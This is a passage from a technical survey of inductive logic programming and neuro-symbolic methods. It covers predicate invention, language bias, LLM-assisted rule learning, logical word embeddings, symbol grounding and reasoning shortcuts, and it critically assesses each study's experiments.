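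*Neural Networks for Relational Data* (2019) describes another method, which takes its columns directly from bottom clauses, one for each literal in the body, and trains two kinds of neural network on the resulting table. The conversion sometimes left very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, as in a data set about films, and this could make the network's predictions much worse.

### Feeding the columns to a neural network

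A deep relational machine is a deep neural network whose inputs are columns of this kind. In *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information* (2018), each input is a conjunction of predicates that is true or false for a given example. Ideally, the network would receive every possible feature and training would cancel the useless ones by setting their outgoing weights to zero, but first-order logic allows too many features to list.

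A reader can understand the inputs to such a network without understanding how it reaches its predictions. In the perceptron, a reader can still work out what two weights do together. But a deep network may pass thousands of columns through several layers of weights, and knowing what each column means isn't enough to work out how the network combines them. The 2018 work therefore has to construct logical explanations for the network's predictions as a separate step.

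Compositional relational machines are neural networks meant to keep the meaning of their nodes clear beyond the input layer. In *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors*, Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues (2022) attach a logical feature to every node. Input nodes hold simple features from a mode language, and each later node holds a feature composed from those of the nodes that feed into it. The paper proves that two composition operators are enough to derive all the complex features in the language. In the trains example, one can join "has a short car" to "has a closed car" and then require the two cars to be the same. A randomised procedure builds the network's structure, and ordinary gradient descent sets its weights.

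Each node therefore has a readable label and a continuous activation that depends on the learned weights. A reader can learn from the label when the feature is true, but not how strongly the node affects the prediction. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the machines found appropriate explanations on two synthetic data sets. They also used the machines to explain a leading black-box model's predictions on ten real data sets. In the second case, the machine describes another model, so its readable nodes don't show that the black box computes the same features.

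### What a narrow or a wide language costs

Every method so far depends on the language the user chooses. If the language is too wide, the search may never finish, and a wrong clause is more likely to fit the examples by chance. Cropper and Dumančić cite a theorem by Blumer and colleagues to explain that if two languages both contain the right answer, searching the smaller one leads to fewer errors. But if the language is too narrow, it may not contain the right answer. A user who limits the train clauses to two body literals can never obtain "has a short closed car", which needs three.

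Finding the balance takes a lot of work. Cropper and colleagues report that users often adjust mode declarations by trial and error, and that a single wrong argument type will probably prevent the system from finding a good solution. They think the need for "an almost perfect language bias" is severely holding the field back. Users of Aleph also have to set many search parameters, which is difficult even for experts.

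With this tuning, the user may supply much of what the system seems to learn. If the user of the trains data declares only `has_car`, `short` and `closed`, four bodies remain, and the learner makes just two yes-or-no choices. The user can supply even more with a metarule, which is a template for a clause with the predicates left blank, such as `P(A) :- Q(A, B), R(B), S(B)`. This template limits the answer to one part with two properties, so the learner only fills in the predicate names.

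*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) uses a task about even numbers to criticize mode declarations for specifying too much. The declarations name the exact predicate that may appear in the rule's body and which of its arguments may be a new variable. The paper's system uses looser templates, which state how many new variables a rule may have and whether it may use predicates that the learner defines.

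In a simulated robotics experiment, Borys and Stepanova (2026), in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, used Popper to learn how to build towers from blocks. They split the task into three predicates for which material belongs at each level, what counts as a tower, and where towers may stand. Popper needed 243 demonstrations on average to learn all three correctly, or 77 when the researchers picked the demonstrations by hand. The training towers were at most three blocks high, but the learned rules also worked for towers of four.

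However, each predicate to be learned had its own hand-made language. The language for towers allowed recursion and contained five predicates: the first element of a list, the rest of a list, an empty list, the next level up, and the material rule from the previous stage. The learned definition uses recursion and all five predicates, so Popper had to arrange them into two correct clauses but didn't have to work out which ones were relevant. For tower locations, the researchers did include a distracting predicate. They acknowledge that the system relies on manual engineering and that restrictive languages need careful tuning.

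A narrow language can be legitimate. A chemist who knows which properties of a molecule could matter contributes real knowledge by restricting the language to them, and the learner then needs fewer examples. Tuning the language amounts to hand-coding when the user chooses the limits to fit the answer, for instance by removing predicates until the expected rule appears. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the language before they see any results, using one language for many tasks, or adding irrelevant predicates. *Inductive general game playing* (2019), in which ILP systems learn the rules of games, came close to following these practices. The researchers gave Aleph all the predicates available for each game, let it infer the mode declarations, and kept its default parameters.

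### Language models in the search

*Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2025) uses large language models to choose the language in which rules are written. One model, the Actor, reads a small sample of texts and proposes predicates, their types and directions, and limits on clause length. A second model, the Critic, looks for missing or redundant predicates, while a program checks the syntax. After at most five rounds, a third model translates all the texts into facts, and the ILP solver MaxSynth searches for rules that balance size against errors.

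They tested the system on two synthetic tasks. In Shoes, the learner must decide whether a pair of shoes is suitable for business from properties such as colour and material. In Zendo, it must find a rule about several pieces and the relations between them, such as a small blue piece touching a red one. Each data set in the main experiment had 100 examples, two underlying rules and 10% of its training labels flipped. The comparison methods, Iterative Hypothesis Refinement and HypoGeniC, have language models write the hypotheses themselves, as code or as text. The ranges below cover the language models tested with each method:

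| Method | Accuracy on Shoes | Accuracy on Zendo |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-made language with MaxSynth | 87.9–88.3% | 76.7–81.3% |
| Iterative Hypothesis Refinement | 95.0–98.3% | 46.7–60.0% |
| HypoGeniC | 51.7–83.3% | 46.7–73.3% |

The logical search helped most on Zendo, where the rules involve relations, and its results depended little on the choice of language model. On Shoes, Iterative Hypothesis Refinement was clearly better with three of the models but failed completely with a fourth. Each of the three runs had only 20 test examples. The task was also easier than it would be with real documents, because Yang and colleagues generated the texts from logical facts using fixed templates, so the wording already contained the right predicates.

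A language model can also write the clauses. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) keeps Popper's three steps but replaces the constraint solver with a language model. It gives the model the permitted predicates, all the background knowledge and all the examples, and requests three candidate programs, which Prolog tests. If none is correct, the next prompt includes examples that the best candidate got wrong and states whether it was too general or too specific. If a candidate covers some positive examples and no negative ones, ALBI keeps that candidate's good clauses and requests others to cover the remaining positive examples.

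On 30 tasks from Popper's own benchmark collection, ALBI found a complete and consistent program every time with each of three language models, as did Popper:

| System | Average rounds | Average time | Average rounds with renamed predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 6.8 | 82 seconds | Not tested |
| ALBI with GPT 5.4 Pro | 1.4 | 1,632 seconds | 1.9 |
| ALBI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 398 seconds | 2.5 |
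| ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 334 seconds | 2.6 |

The two systems' round counts are not directly comparable, because one ALBI round involves three candidates and a long computation by the language model. Popper was faster on average, though not on every task. On one, it took almost 20 minutes and ten rounds, while ALBI needed one or two rounds. Popper can also search its whole language and establish that no solution exists, but ALBI has no such guarantee.

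The last column comes from a test of whether the models relied on familiar names. `parent(X, Y)` suggests a family relationship, so Benterki and colleagues replaced every predicate name with a code such as `p1`. The models still solved all 30 tasks but needed more rounds, which is good evidence that they can work from the structure of the data. It doesn't rule out that they had been trained on the tasks, since the benchmark is public and renaming doesn't change each problem's structure. Renaming could also make the resulting programs harder to read, as in one Zendo task where ALBI's answer grew from two rules to seven.

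ALBI's declared language is looser than Popper's, with no limits on clause length or the number of variables, but its language model also has preferences from training. The model also goes beyond the declared language. In the original version of that Zendo task, it used an inequality test that the user had not declared and found a solution in four rounds, while Popper took 26. Users therefore have less to declare, but readers can no longer tell from the declarations what the learned rules may contain.

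The success rate counts programs that fit the given examples, so it doesn't measure how well those programs classify new examples. This mattered in a task about analysing computer programs, for which the benchmark has no negative examples. Gemini wrote the correct textbook rules in one round, while Popper returned a program that relied on coincidences in the data. GPT also found a correct rule, but ALBI's final step asks the model for a simpler version, and that version was incorrect but still passed every test.

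## Inventing new concepts and learning representations without labels

The methods described so far build clauses from a fixed list of predicates, written by a user or a language model. A learner that has `mother` and `father` but no `parent` must write out both cases whenever it needs to refer to parents. Predicate invention lets the learner define `parent` as a new predicate. Cropper and Dumančić compare this to a programmer writing a new function to avoid repeating code or to make a program easier to read.

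Some systems invent predicates to explain labelled examples. Others work without labels and look for concepts that describe the data as a whole, much as a sparse autoencoder does for a network's activations.

### How a new predicate shortens a program

The classic example is learning what a grandparent is from facts about mothers and fathers. Without invention, the learner needs one clause for each combination:

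```
grandparent(X,Z) :- mother(X,Y), mother(Y,Z).
grandparent(X,Z) :- mother(X,Y), father(Y,Z).
grandparent(X,Z) :- father(X,Y), mother(Y,Z).
grandparent(X,Z) :- father(X,Y), father(Y,Z).
```

Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, contrast this with a program that uses an invented predicate, `inv`:

```
inv(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
inv(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
grandparent(X,Z) :- inv(X,Y), inv(Y,Z).
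```

The new predicate means "parent". The first program has four clauses of three literals each, 12 in total, and the second has 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. The gap widens for longer chains. Defining great-grandparents takes eight clauses and 32 literals without the new predicate, but three clauses and 8 literals with it. Program size matters because an ILP system's running time often depends on the size of the smallest solution. Smaller programs also take fewer examples to learn, according to Cropper and Dumančić.

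A new predicate doesn't always make a program shorter. In the trains puzzle, a learner could invent a predicate for "short and closed", but the rule and the definition together would have six literals instead of the original four. The definition adds three literals and each use removes one, so the program gets shorter only if the predicate is used at least four times.

Cropper and Morel call invention useful if some solution with an invented predicate has fewer literals than every solution without one. They call it necessary if the language contains no solution without an invented predicate, so whether it is necessary depends on the language bias. Their experiments allow at most three clauses, which would rule out the four-clause definition of a grandparent but not the shorter one that uses an invented predicate.

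Inventing a predicate is difficult because the learner has to decide when to invent one, how many arguments to give it, and what types those arguments have. An earlier system, Metagol, relies on metarules, the clause templates mentioned above. If its only template is "P holds of A and B if Q links A to C and R links C to B", it cannot write a single clause that drops four elements from a list, but it can invent a predicate that drops two and use it twice. Metagol finds no solution, however, unless the user supplies the right templates.

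POPPI, Cropper and Morel's extension of Popper, needs no templates. If a program may have n clauses, POPPI allows up to n − 1 invented predicates and tries different numbers of arguments for each. Every invented predicate must be defined and must appear in the body of some clause, and POPPI infers its argument types from how the program uses it. Cropper and Morel report that invention greatly improved learning on problems designed to benefit from it, and that it did not add too much overhead on a problem that did not need it.

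All these systems use labels to guide invention. The learner keeps `inv` because it helps define `grandparent`, a target that someone had to choose first.

### Concepts that let the data be rebuilt

An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it, so it needs no labels. Dumančić, Guns and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Relational Representations with Auto-encoding Logic Programs*, built one out of clauses instead of neural layers. Its encoder is a set of clauses that turns the original facts into facts about invented predicates, which they call latent predicates. Its decoder is a second set of clauses that turns the latent facts back into the original ones. In an example about the characters of *Star Wars*, the two sets include these clauses, where the semicolon means "or":

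```
latent1(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y) ; father(X,Y).
mother(X,Y)  :- latent1(X,Y), latent2(X).
```

The predicate `latent1` again means "parent", although no one asked for a definition of grandparents or any other concept. If `latent2` is true of women, the decoder clause recovers exactly the facts about mothers.

The reconstruction loss is |D(E(KB)) Δ KB|, where KB is the set of original facts, E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and Δ picks out the facts that are in one set but not in the other. For instance, if the decoder gives Darth Vader a green sabre instead of a red one, the loss is 2, one for the missing fact and one for the false fact. The program learns the clauses in four steps:

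1. **List encoder clauses.** It writes down every body up to a chosen length in which the predicates share a variable, and gives each one a new latent predicate as its head.
2. **List decoder clauses.** It combines the latent predicates in the same way to form bodies, with the original predicates as heads.
3. **Prune.** It removes duplicates, along with any decoder clause for which more than half of the facts it produces are false. In the experiments, pruning removed over half of the candidates.
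4. **Select.** A constraint solver looks for the subset of clauses with the lowest loss. Finding the true optimum is impossible for all but the smallest problems, so the solver repeatedly keeps part of its best solution and searches over the rest.

Without another limit, the program could reach a loss of zero by copying every fact under a new name. Dumančić and colleagues therefore limit the average number of facts per latent predicate to γG, where G is the average for the original predicates and the user sets γ. The *Star Wars* data have nine facts about five predicates, so G is 1.8. If γ is 1, the limit is also 1.8. `latent1` has four facts because it holds for four pairs, so the solver could select it only together with latent predicates that have fewer facts and bring the average down to the limit.

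To test whether the new concepts are useful, they trained Markov logic networks, which are sets of weighted logical formulas that give probabilities for unknown facts. They ran the same learner once on the original predicates and once on the latent ones, and scored the results by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. With the latent predicates, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.68 on Cora-ER, a data set of publications. It rose by about 0.18 on data about films and about web pages, and by 0.09 on data about a university department.

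Part of this gain probably comes from the limit of three literals per formula in both networks. A latent predicate can stand for several original literals, so the second network could express longer conditions. Dumančić and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that the limit does not harm prediction, but they explain the Cora-ER result by saying that the first network could not express the rule that publications with similar titles, the same authors and the same venue are identical. The experiment shows that the latent predicates pack useful conditions into short formulas, but not that they would beat the original predicates if the formulas could be longer.

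*Turning 30* (2020), a survey of ILP, notes that the method improved prediction even though the invention step doesn't depend on the later task. But on Cora-ER, the latent predicates that led to the best predictions were among the worst at rebuilding the data. Dumančić and colleagues suggest that the facts these predicates failed to rebuild were noisy or irrelevant. A low reconstruction loss is therefore not enough to show that a program has found useful concepts, and it doesn't measure whether people can read them.

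### Rules as coarser views of the data

In *Information Lattice Learning*, Yu, Evans and Varshney (2023) make simplicity for human readers the main goal and accept a less accurate reconstruction in return. Their basic unit is a partition, which divides all possible data points into groups. They add up how much of the data falls into each group and call the resulting coarser version of the data a rule. The term is looser than in ILP, because a rule can state a tendency such as "most birds fly".

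In their example, Tom and Jerry each play one note at a time on a piano with 12 keys. There are 144 possible pairs of notes, and the data show how often each pair occurs. People quickly see two patterns: Jerry always plays a higher key than Tom, and Tom plays only black keys. Each pattern corresponds to a simple partition of the pairs, one by which player has the higher key and the other by the colour of Tom's key.

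In its first phase, the method builds a lattice of partitions, ordered from fine to coarse, out of simple built-in ideas that psychologists consider innate in humans. This phase uses no data, so the same lattice can serve several subjects. In the second phase, the program projects the data onto the partitions and searches for a few simple rules that together explain much of the data. It can also go from rules to data that satisfy them, which Yu and colleagues call lifting. If the keyboard starts at C, the two rules about Tom and Jerry narrow the 144 pairs to 27. The most even data set that satisfies both rules contains each of these pairs equally often.

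Standard clustering did not find these patterns. Yu and colleagues ran k-means on the raw data and on four transformed versions, then compared the clusters with six groups that people see: the pairs in which Jerry is higher, and one group for each of Tom's five black keys. They measured overlap by dividing the number of points two groups share by the number of points in at least one of them. No cluster reached an overlap of 0.5 with any of the six groups, while their method recovered all six exactly.

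The comparison favours Yu and colleagues' method, because k-means uses only distances between points and the example has patterns that a person would notice at once. The built-in ideas act as a language bias, so the lattice can contain only concepts that can be formed from them. Yu and colleagues also report that the method recovered parts of music theory from scores and chemical laws from molecules. Simple classifiers using its rules recognised handwritten digits at a human level after seeing one to ten examples of each.

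### Defining a word by the words around it

The individual numbers in a word embedding usually have no meaning of their own. *Tsetlin Machine Embedding* (Bhattarai, Granmo and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with features such as "the text contains *hot*, *cup* and *black*". In work on Tsetlin machines, a conjunction like this is called a clause, though it lacks the head that a clause has in ILP.

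Each clause has a Tsetlin automaton for every possible literal, which is a counter with states from 1 to 2N. The clause includes the literal if the counter is above N and excludes it otherwise. Training moves the counter up or down one state at a time, so a literal that has often proved useful takes several steps to remove.

The machine learns by predicting a hidden word. It takes the set of words in a text, hides the target word, and adds up the weights of all clauses that are true of the rest. If the total is zero or more, it predicts that the target word is present. It then updates a random selection of clauses, and the closer the total is to its goal, the fewer clauses change. For clauses with a positive weight, the updates are as follows:

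| Is the target word in the text? | Is the clause true? | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Words in the text move up one state, and each absent word moves down with probability 1/s. The clause's weight rises by 1. |
| Yes | No | Each word moves down with probability 1/s. |
| No | Yes | Absent words that the clause excludes move up one state. The clause's weight falls by 1. |
| No | No | Nothing changes. |

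The user chooses s. A larger value makes words drop out less often, so clauses become longer and more specific. Clauses with a negative weight follow the same scheme with the first column reversed, because they are meant to recognise texts without the target word.

Suppose that N is 2, so states 3 and 4 include a word, and that a clause for "coffee" starts with only "hot" included. Three texts could change it like this:

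| Text | State of "hot" | State of "cup" | State of "black" | Clause afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 2 | hot |
| coffee, hot, cup | 4 | 3 | 2 | hot and cup |
| hot, cup (no coffee) | 4 | 3 | 3 | hot, cup and black |
| coffee, hot, black | 4 | 2 | 3 | hot and black |

The first text contains both "cup" and "coffee", so the clause becomes more specific. The second lacks "coffee" but the clause is still true, so "black" is added to the clause, which then no longer matches that text. The third contains "coffee" but not "cup", so the clause is false. Each word may then move down, but in this example only "cup" does.

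Bhattarai and colleagues trained 600 clauses on the One Billion Word data set, a standard collection of English text. The set of clauses is the same for every word, and a word's representation records which of them have a positive weight for it. The words "heart" and "surgery" share the clauses "went and hospital" and "old and disease and patient". "Heart" also has "woman and love", and "surgery" has "injury and game and racing". A reader can see from these clauses what the two words have in common and that "heart" has a second meaning.

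But these clauses can be misleading. To make rare words more frequent, each training example merges 25 documents into one set of words. A clause is true of an example if its words occur anywhere in those documents, so "injury", "game" and "racing" may come from different documents. The published picture also shows only 11 clauses for eight words, while each word has links to up to 10% of the clauses, which can mean 60.

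### How the logical embeddings compare

Word2Vec learns word embeddings by training a neural network on neighbouring words, FastText extends Word2Vec, and GloVe computes embeddings from counts of how often words occur together. A common test compares the similarity of two words' embeddings with human ratings of how similar the words are. Bhattarai and colleagues trained these three methods and a Tsetlin machine on the same text and tested them on six sets of word pairs. The average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.58 for Word2Vec, 0.57 for GloVe, 0.54 for FastText and 0.52 for the Tsetlin machine. The Tsetlin machine was furthest behind Word2Vec on SimLex-999, where it scored 0.14 and Word2Vec scored 0.26.

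They also report a cosine score, on which the Tsetlin machine does better, averaging 0.89 against 0.85 for Word2Vec. But this score can be high even for unrelated lists of positive numbers. On SimLex-999 it was 0.76 for the Tsetlin machine despite the very weak rank correlation, so the rank correlations are better evidence.

In another test, a neural network used the embeddings to classify texts in six data sets. The purely logical embedding beat GloVe on three and lost on three, always by less than 1.3 percentage points. This is a good result, since the GloVe vectors came from about five times as much text and the Tsetlin machine had no embedding for a fifth of the words. The abstract's claim of beating GloVe on all six tasks applies only to a hybrid that used GloVe vectors for those words.

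The early version scaled poorly because its embeddings belonged to a fixed set of words, and adding one word meant retraining everything. *Omni TM-AE* (Kadhim, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) trains each word separately and computes its embedding from the states of all literals, including those the clauses exclude. For each word in the vocabulary, it subtracts the state of the negated literal from the state of the plain literal, averages the difference over the positively weighted clauses, and rounds down. With a vocabulary of 40,000 words, every embedding has 40,000 numbers, each corresponding to a named word.

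They tested the method on five sets of word pairs, on classifying film reviews with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, and on grouping documents from five collections. Higher is better in every column:

| Embedding | Similarity (Spearman) | Similarity (Kendall) | Review accuracy | Clustering (NMI) | Clustering (ARI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni TM-AE | 0.546 | 0.393 | 0.830 | 0.370 | 0.157 |
| Word2Vec | 0.545 | 0.376 | 0.835 | 0.388 | 0.154 |
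| FastText | 0.550 | 0.382 | 0.733 | 0.386 | 0.153 |
| GloVe | 0.512 | 0.353 | 0.813 | 0.369 | 0.141 |

The new embeddings are about as good as the older neural ones on similarity and clustering, though the older ones had only 100 numbers per word. For the review test, Kadhim and colleagues used each embedding to replace 5% of the words in every review and then classified the altered texts. They gave positive reviews close neighbours of the original words and negative reviews more distant ones, so the replacements themselves could reveal the label. The test therefore does not support a strong claim that the method outperforms BERT, an older neural language model that scored 0.811.

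The increase in scale made the clauses harder to read. In one clause for "happy", the only word above the threshold is "fox". The logical expression leaves out words such as "sad", "angry" and "rich" because they are below it. In a clause trained with 40,000 words, the plain words are all in states up to about 25, well below the threshold of 128. A reader therefore has to look at the states instead of the clause. For "driving", the words with high states include "vehicle", "license", "road" and "safe", which is easy to understand. But a list of words with scores is not true or false of a text, so these embeddings are directions in a space with named axes, and no longer symbolic features in the sense used here.

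The names do help when a result looks odd. In a plot of the embeddings, "partner" appeared near "engineer" and the technology words rather than near words for relationships. Kadhim and colleagues found "partner" together with "network" in 552 documents and with "software" in 355. The explanation is plausible, but it came from searching the training text, which a researcher could also do for a neural embedding.

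### Names for invented predicates

A predicate's name affects how easily people can read a program but not what the program computes, which is the same whether the predicate is called `inv`, `parent` or `banana`. Yu and colleagues conclude from a similar observation that names are inessential, since a partition already captures the concept. But a reader who meets `inv` in a long program has to look up its definition each time, along with the definitions of any other invented predicates it uses. A good name saves this work, though a wrong name is worse than none because it leads the reader to expect something that the program doesn't do.

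In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to name predicates in small logic programs. Each model suggested three names per predicate and chose one. Four models then scored the proposals, giving 1 for a correct name, 0.5 for one that was too general and 0 for a wrong one. For most of the programs, 14 people also scored the names.

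The stronger models did well on familiar concepts. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini named every family relation correctly, while three smaller models named few or none. But most models misnamed a predicate in a program about arithmetic. It meant "is a divisor of", and they called it "divisible", which reverses the relation, since 3 is a divisor of 12 but is not divisible by 12. All the model judges preferred the wrong name, while the human judges chose the right one.

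In another program, a predicate that multiplied two numbers appeared only in the rule for the least common multiple, and the program gave the models no definition of it. The model judges preferred a name meaning "find an intermediate result for the least common multiple" to "multiply". That name describes the predicate's role in one rule, so it would mislead readers if another rule used the same predicate.

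Real output from Popper shows how a name can be plausible but imprecise. In a program about routes, the invented predicate holds if a two-way or one-way road leads from one place to the next. Two models suggested `is_connected`, which Gentili and colleagues accept as appropriate. But a reader can't tell from the name that the connection is a single step, or that it may work in only one direction. A third suggestion, "can reach", describes the whole route instead of one step, yet two of the three judges gave it half a point.

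The method failed on a real chemistry data set with 24 unnamed predicates. Gentili and colleagues could not tell whether the suggestions were meaningful and concluded that a chemist would have to decide. The models were mostly from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the method succeeded on textbook concepts that were probably in the models' training data, and invention is most valuable when it produces concepts not found in textbooks.

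### Inventing the name and the definition together

*ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write each new predicate's name and definition together. The model receives five positive and two negative examples, the existing predicates, and a pool of predicates and rules from earlier tasks. It proposes new predicates, and Prolog runs each definition on some of the examples. The model then receives the results for positive and negative examples side by side and can revise its proposal for up to three rounds. Aleph then learns a rule from the old and new predicates.

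They tested the system on nine types of poker hand, with seven language models and five runs each. To hide the game, they presented each hand as a train whose five cars had shapes for suits and load numbers for ranks. A run counted as a success only if it ended with the rule that the researchers considered correct:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone | 0 of 9 hands |
| Language model invents predicates, no check | 58% |
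| Language model checks its own predicates | 73% |
| Prolog checks the predicates (ADVENT) | 80% |
| ADVENT without the pool | 67% |

For one pair, the system invented this predicate, shown here in poker terms:

```
has_duplicate_rank(Hand) :-
    exist_card(Hand, C), exist_card(Hand, D), C \= D,
    rank(C, R), rank(D, R).
```

The final rule is that a hand is one pair if it has a duplicate rank. Together, the rule and the definition have 8 literals. When Aleph worked alone with a fixed position for each card, it succeeded on six of the nine hands, but it needed ten clauses for one pair, one for each pair of positions, with 40 literals. Without fixed positions, it scored zero because it had no way to require two different cards. A user could have fixed this by declaring an inequality test, so the score partly reflects a narrow language. Yu and colleagues also did not compare ADVENT with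 a system that invents predicates without a language model, such as POPPI.

The name `has_duplicate_rank` matches its definition well, but the target's name, `one_pair`, is less accurate. Three of a kind and a full house also contain a duplicate rank, so the program classifies both as `one_pair`, although someone who knows poker would expect that name to exclude higher hands. The rule still counts as correct because the negative examples for each type of hand came only from lower-ranked hands.

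There is a subtler mismatch between the name and definition of `has_consecutive_ranks`, which the system invented for straights. The definition requires the highest rank to be exactly four above the lowest, with no duplicates. Because an ace counts as 1, the predicate is false for 10, jack, queen, king, ace, which players would call consecutive. Aleph added a separate clause for that case, so straights were still classified correctly.

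Prolog cannot catch such errors, because it runs the definition without using the name's English meaning. One way to check a name would be to hide the definition, have someone predict from the name alone when the predicate holds, and compare those predictions with the program's output. Neither ADVENT nor the renaming study, whose judges saw the rules along with the names, included this test.

In ADVENT, names can also affect what the system learns next, because the language model uses predicates' names and definitions to decide which earlier ones are relevant. The pool of earlier predicates raised the success rate for straight flushes from 63% to 94%, since the model could combine predicates it had invented for flushes and straights. For plain flushes, where a single shared property is enough, the rate fell from 100% to 91%, and the researchers suspect that irrelevant predicates distracted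 the model.

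## Getting logical facts out of images, text and sensor data

A photograph of a train contains pixel colour values, not facts such as `short(c3)`. In nearly all the experiments so far, the learner received its facts ready-made. Grounding means linking a symbol to the raw data it stands for, for example deciding from the pixels whether a car counts as short. An ILP system needs another program to do this, and every mistake that program makes becomes a false fact.

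The user has to decide which facts to extract. As *V-LoL* points out, a picture of a train shows cars, loads and axles, but also screws, wooden bars and reflections. Researchers have tried three ways to extract facts from such data: using a network already trained to recognise the symbols, training a network together with the rules, and asking a general-purpose language or vision model.

### Using a network trained on the symbols

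Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2021), in *FFNSL*, connected a trained image classifier to a logic learner. Their main experiment is a card game in which four players each play a card, and the highest card in player 1's suit wins. Each training example consists of four card images and the number of the winning player. The system works in three steps:

1. A neural network, trained beforehand on labelled images of a standard deck, assigns each image to one of 52 cards.
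2. A converter writes the most likely card for each player as a fact, such as `card(2, jack, hearts)`. It also gives each example a weight based on the network's confidence, so that doubtful examples count for less.
3. The logic learner ILASP receives these facts, the winner, and background knowledge about suits and ranks, and searches for rules that determine who wins.

Cunnington and colleagues made the facts unreliable by replacing a growing share of the training images with images of cards from other decks. The network recognised only 7% of the cards in a deck with Captain America designs, yet 96% of its predictions for that deck had a confidence of at least 0.95. To measure the quality of the learned rules alone, they tested them on correct facts. The rules were far more accurate than a random forest or a neural network trained on the same number of examples when up to 90% of the training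 data came from other decks. Above 90%, the rules still had an accuracy of about 70 to 100% on the Captain America deck and a similar Batman deck, while the other methods fell to about 40%.

The rules survive so many errors partly because a misread card doesn't always spoil an example. Suppose players 1 to 4 hold the 10 of hearts, the jack of hearts, the 4 of clubs and the 8 of spades. If the network mistakes the 8 of spades for the 3 of diamonds, player 2 still wins, and the example still supports the correct rule.

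But a correct rule doesn't help much if the network misidentifies the cards when the system is in use. When Cunnington and colleagues tested the whole system on images, its accuracy fell roughly linearly as the share of unfamiliar cards rose. On a harder deck, with each card shown against a background of other cards, the system did worse than the comparison methods once over 80% of the images were unfamiliar. Those methods mostly predicted player 1, who won 38.6% of the test games.

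Small errors also add up when an example contains many images. In another task, the system had to decide whether a 9×9 Sudoku grid of handwritten digits was valid. One network read 99.27% of ordinary digits correctly, and another, designed to give more cautious confidence scores, read 98.61%. If a grid has 81 digits and the errors are independent, the first network reads the whole grid correctly about 55% of the time and the second about 32%. The system judged grids of ordinary digits more accurately with the first network.

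The approach also worked on real photographs of rooms. The network recognised 87% of ordinary photographs but only 11% after the researchers blurred, recoloured and rotated them. Even when half of the training photographs were distorted this way, the system learned the correct rules for sorting room types into categories such as "home" and "store", although the researchers ran this experiment only once.

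### Training perception and rules together

A network like the card classifier needs labelled images for every symbol. Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, removed this requirement. Their system, NeurRL, learns from time series such as heart recordings and receives only the class of each series:

1. It cuts each series into short overlapping pieces.
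2. An autoencoder turns each piece into a list of numbers, and a clustering method groups similar pieces. Each group becomes a predicate with a number for a name, such as `pattern_2`.
3. It divides the series into regions and calculates how strongly each pattern occurs in each region.
4. A second network combines these values. Its weights are constrained so that each node behaves roughly like "and" and the output like "or".
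5. The system turns the combinations with large weights into rules and keeps the most precise ones.

Training minimises the sum of three errors: how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the pieces, how badly the pieces fit their groups, and how badly the rule network predicts the class. Because every part is differentiable, a wrong prediction can change the groups as well as the rules. When Gao and colleagues replaced the clustering with an ordinary version that training couldn't adjust, the system took longer on all five data sets they tried and was less accurate on four.

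One rule for the heart recordings looks like this:

```
positive :- pattern_2(X), region_1(X), pattern_1(Y), region_2(Y).
```

Of the series that satisfy the rule's body, 83% are positive, and the rule finds 89% of all positive series. But a reader can't tell from the name `pattern_2` what to look for. Gao and colleagues highlighted the matching pieces on a graph and concluded that the signal falls between time points 15 and 25, then rises between 30 and 40. People label the features of a sparse autoencoder in a similar way. The rule's wording is also slightly misleading, because it suggests that one matching piece in the region is enough, while the program checks whether the pattern is the strongest one there.

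The rules averaged 84.2% accuracy over 13 standard data sets, compared with 89.1% for the network they came from and 85.9% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On one data set, the rules scored 76.0% and the network 87.3%, so the rules must leave out information that the network uses and are only partly faithful to it. A user could still run the rules in place of the network and accept the lower accuracy.

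NeurRL discovers its own predicates, but other systems fix the meaning of their predicates in advance. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) trains an image network and rules together on tic-tac-toe boards made of handwritten digits, where 0 stands for X, 1 for O and 2 for an empty cell. The network has three outputs for each cell, one for each meaning. If the training labels record only whether X has won, the network could swap its outputs for O and "empty" in every cell and still make no mistakes, because a line of three Xs doesn't depend on which other cells are O and which are empty.

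### Right answers from wrong symbols

This kind of error is called a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines it as a way of assigning symbols to inputs that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate it with a self-driving car. A network looks at the road and gives values to `pedestrian` and `red_light`, and a fixed rule makes the car stop if either is true. The only training labels are "stop" and "go". Suppose the network learns to make `red_light` true for pedestrians as well as for red lights, and never uses `pedestrian`:

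| On the road | `pedestrian` | `red_light` | Decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | False | False | Go | Go |
| Red light | False | True | Stop | Stop |
| Pedestrian | False | True | Stop | Stop |
| Both | False | True | Stop | Stop |

All four decisions are correct, so no test of the decisions could reveal the problem. But if someone asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian, the system gives a red light as the reason. The error becomes dangerous when another rule uses the same symbols. Marconato and colleagues add a rule that, in an emergency, the car may go if there is no pedestrian, even at a red light. If a pedestrian is on the road during an emergency, `pedestrian` is still false, so the car drives on.

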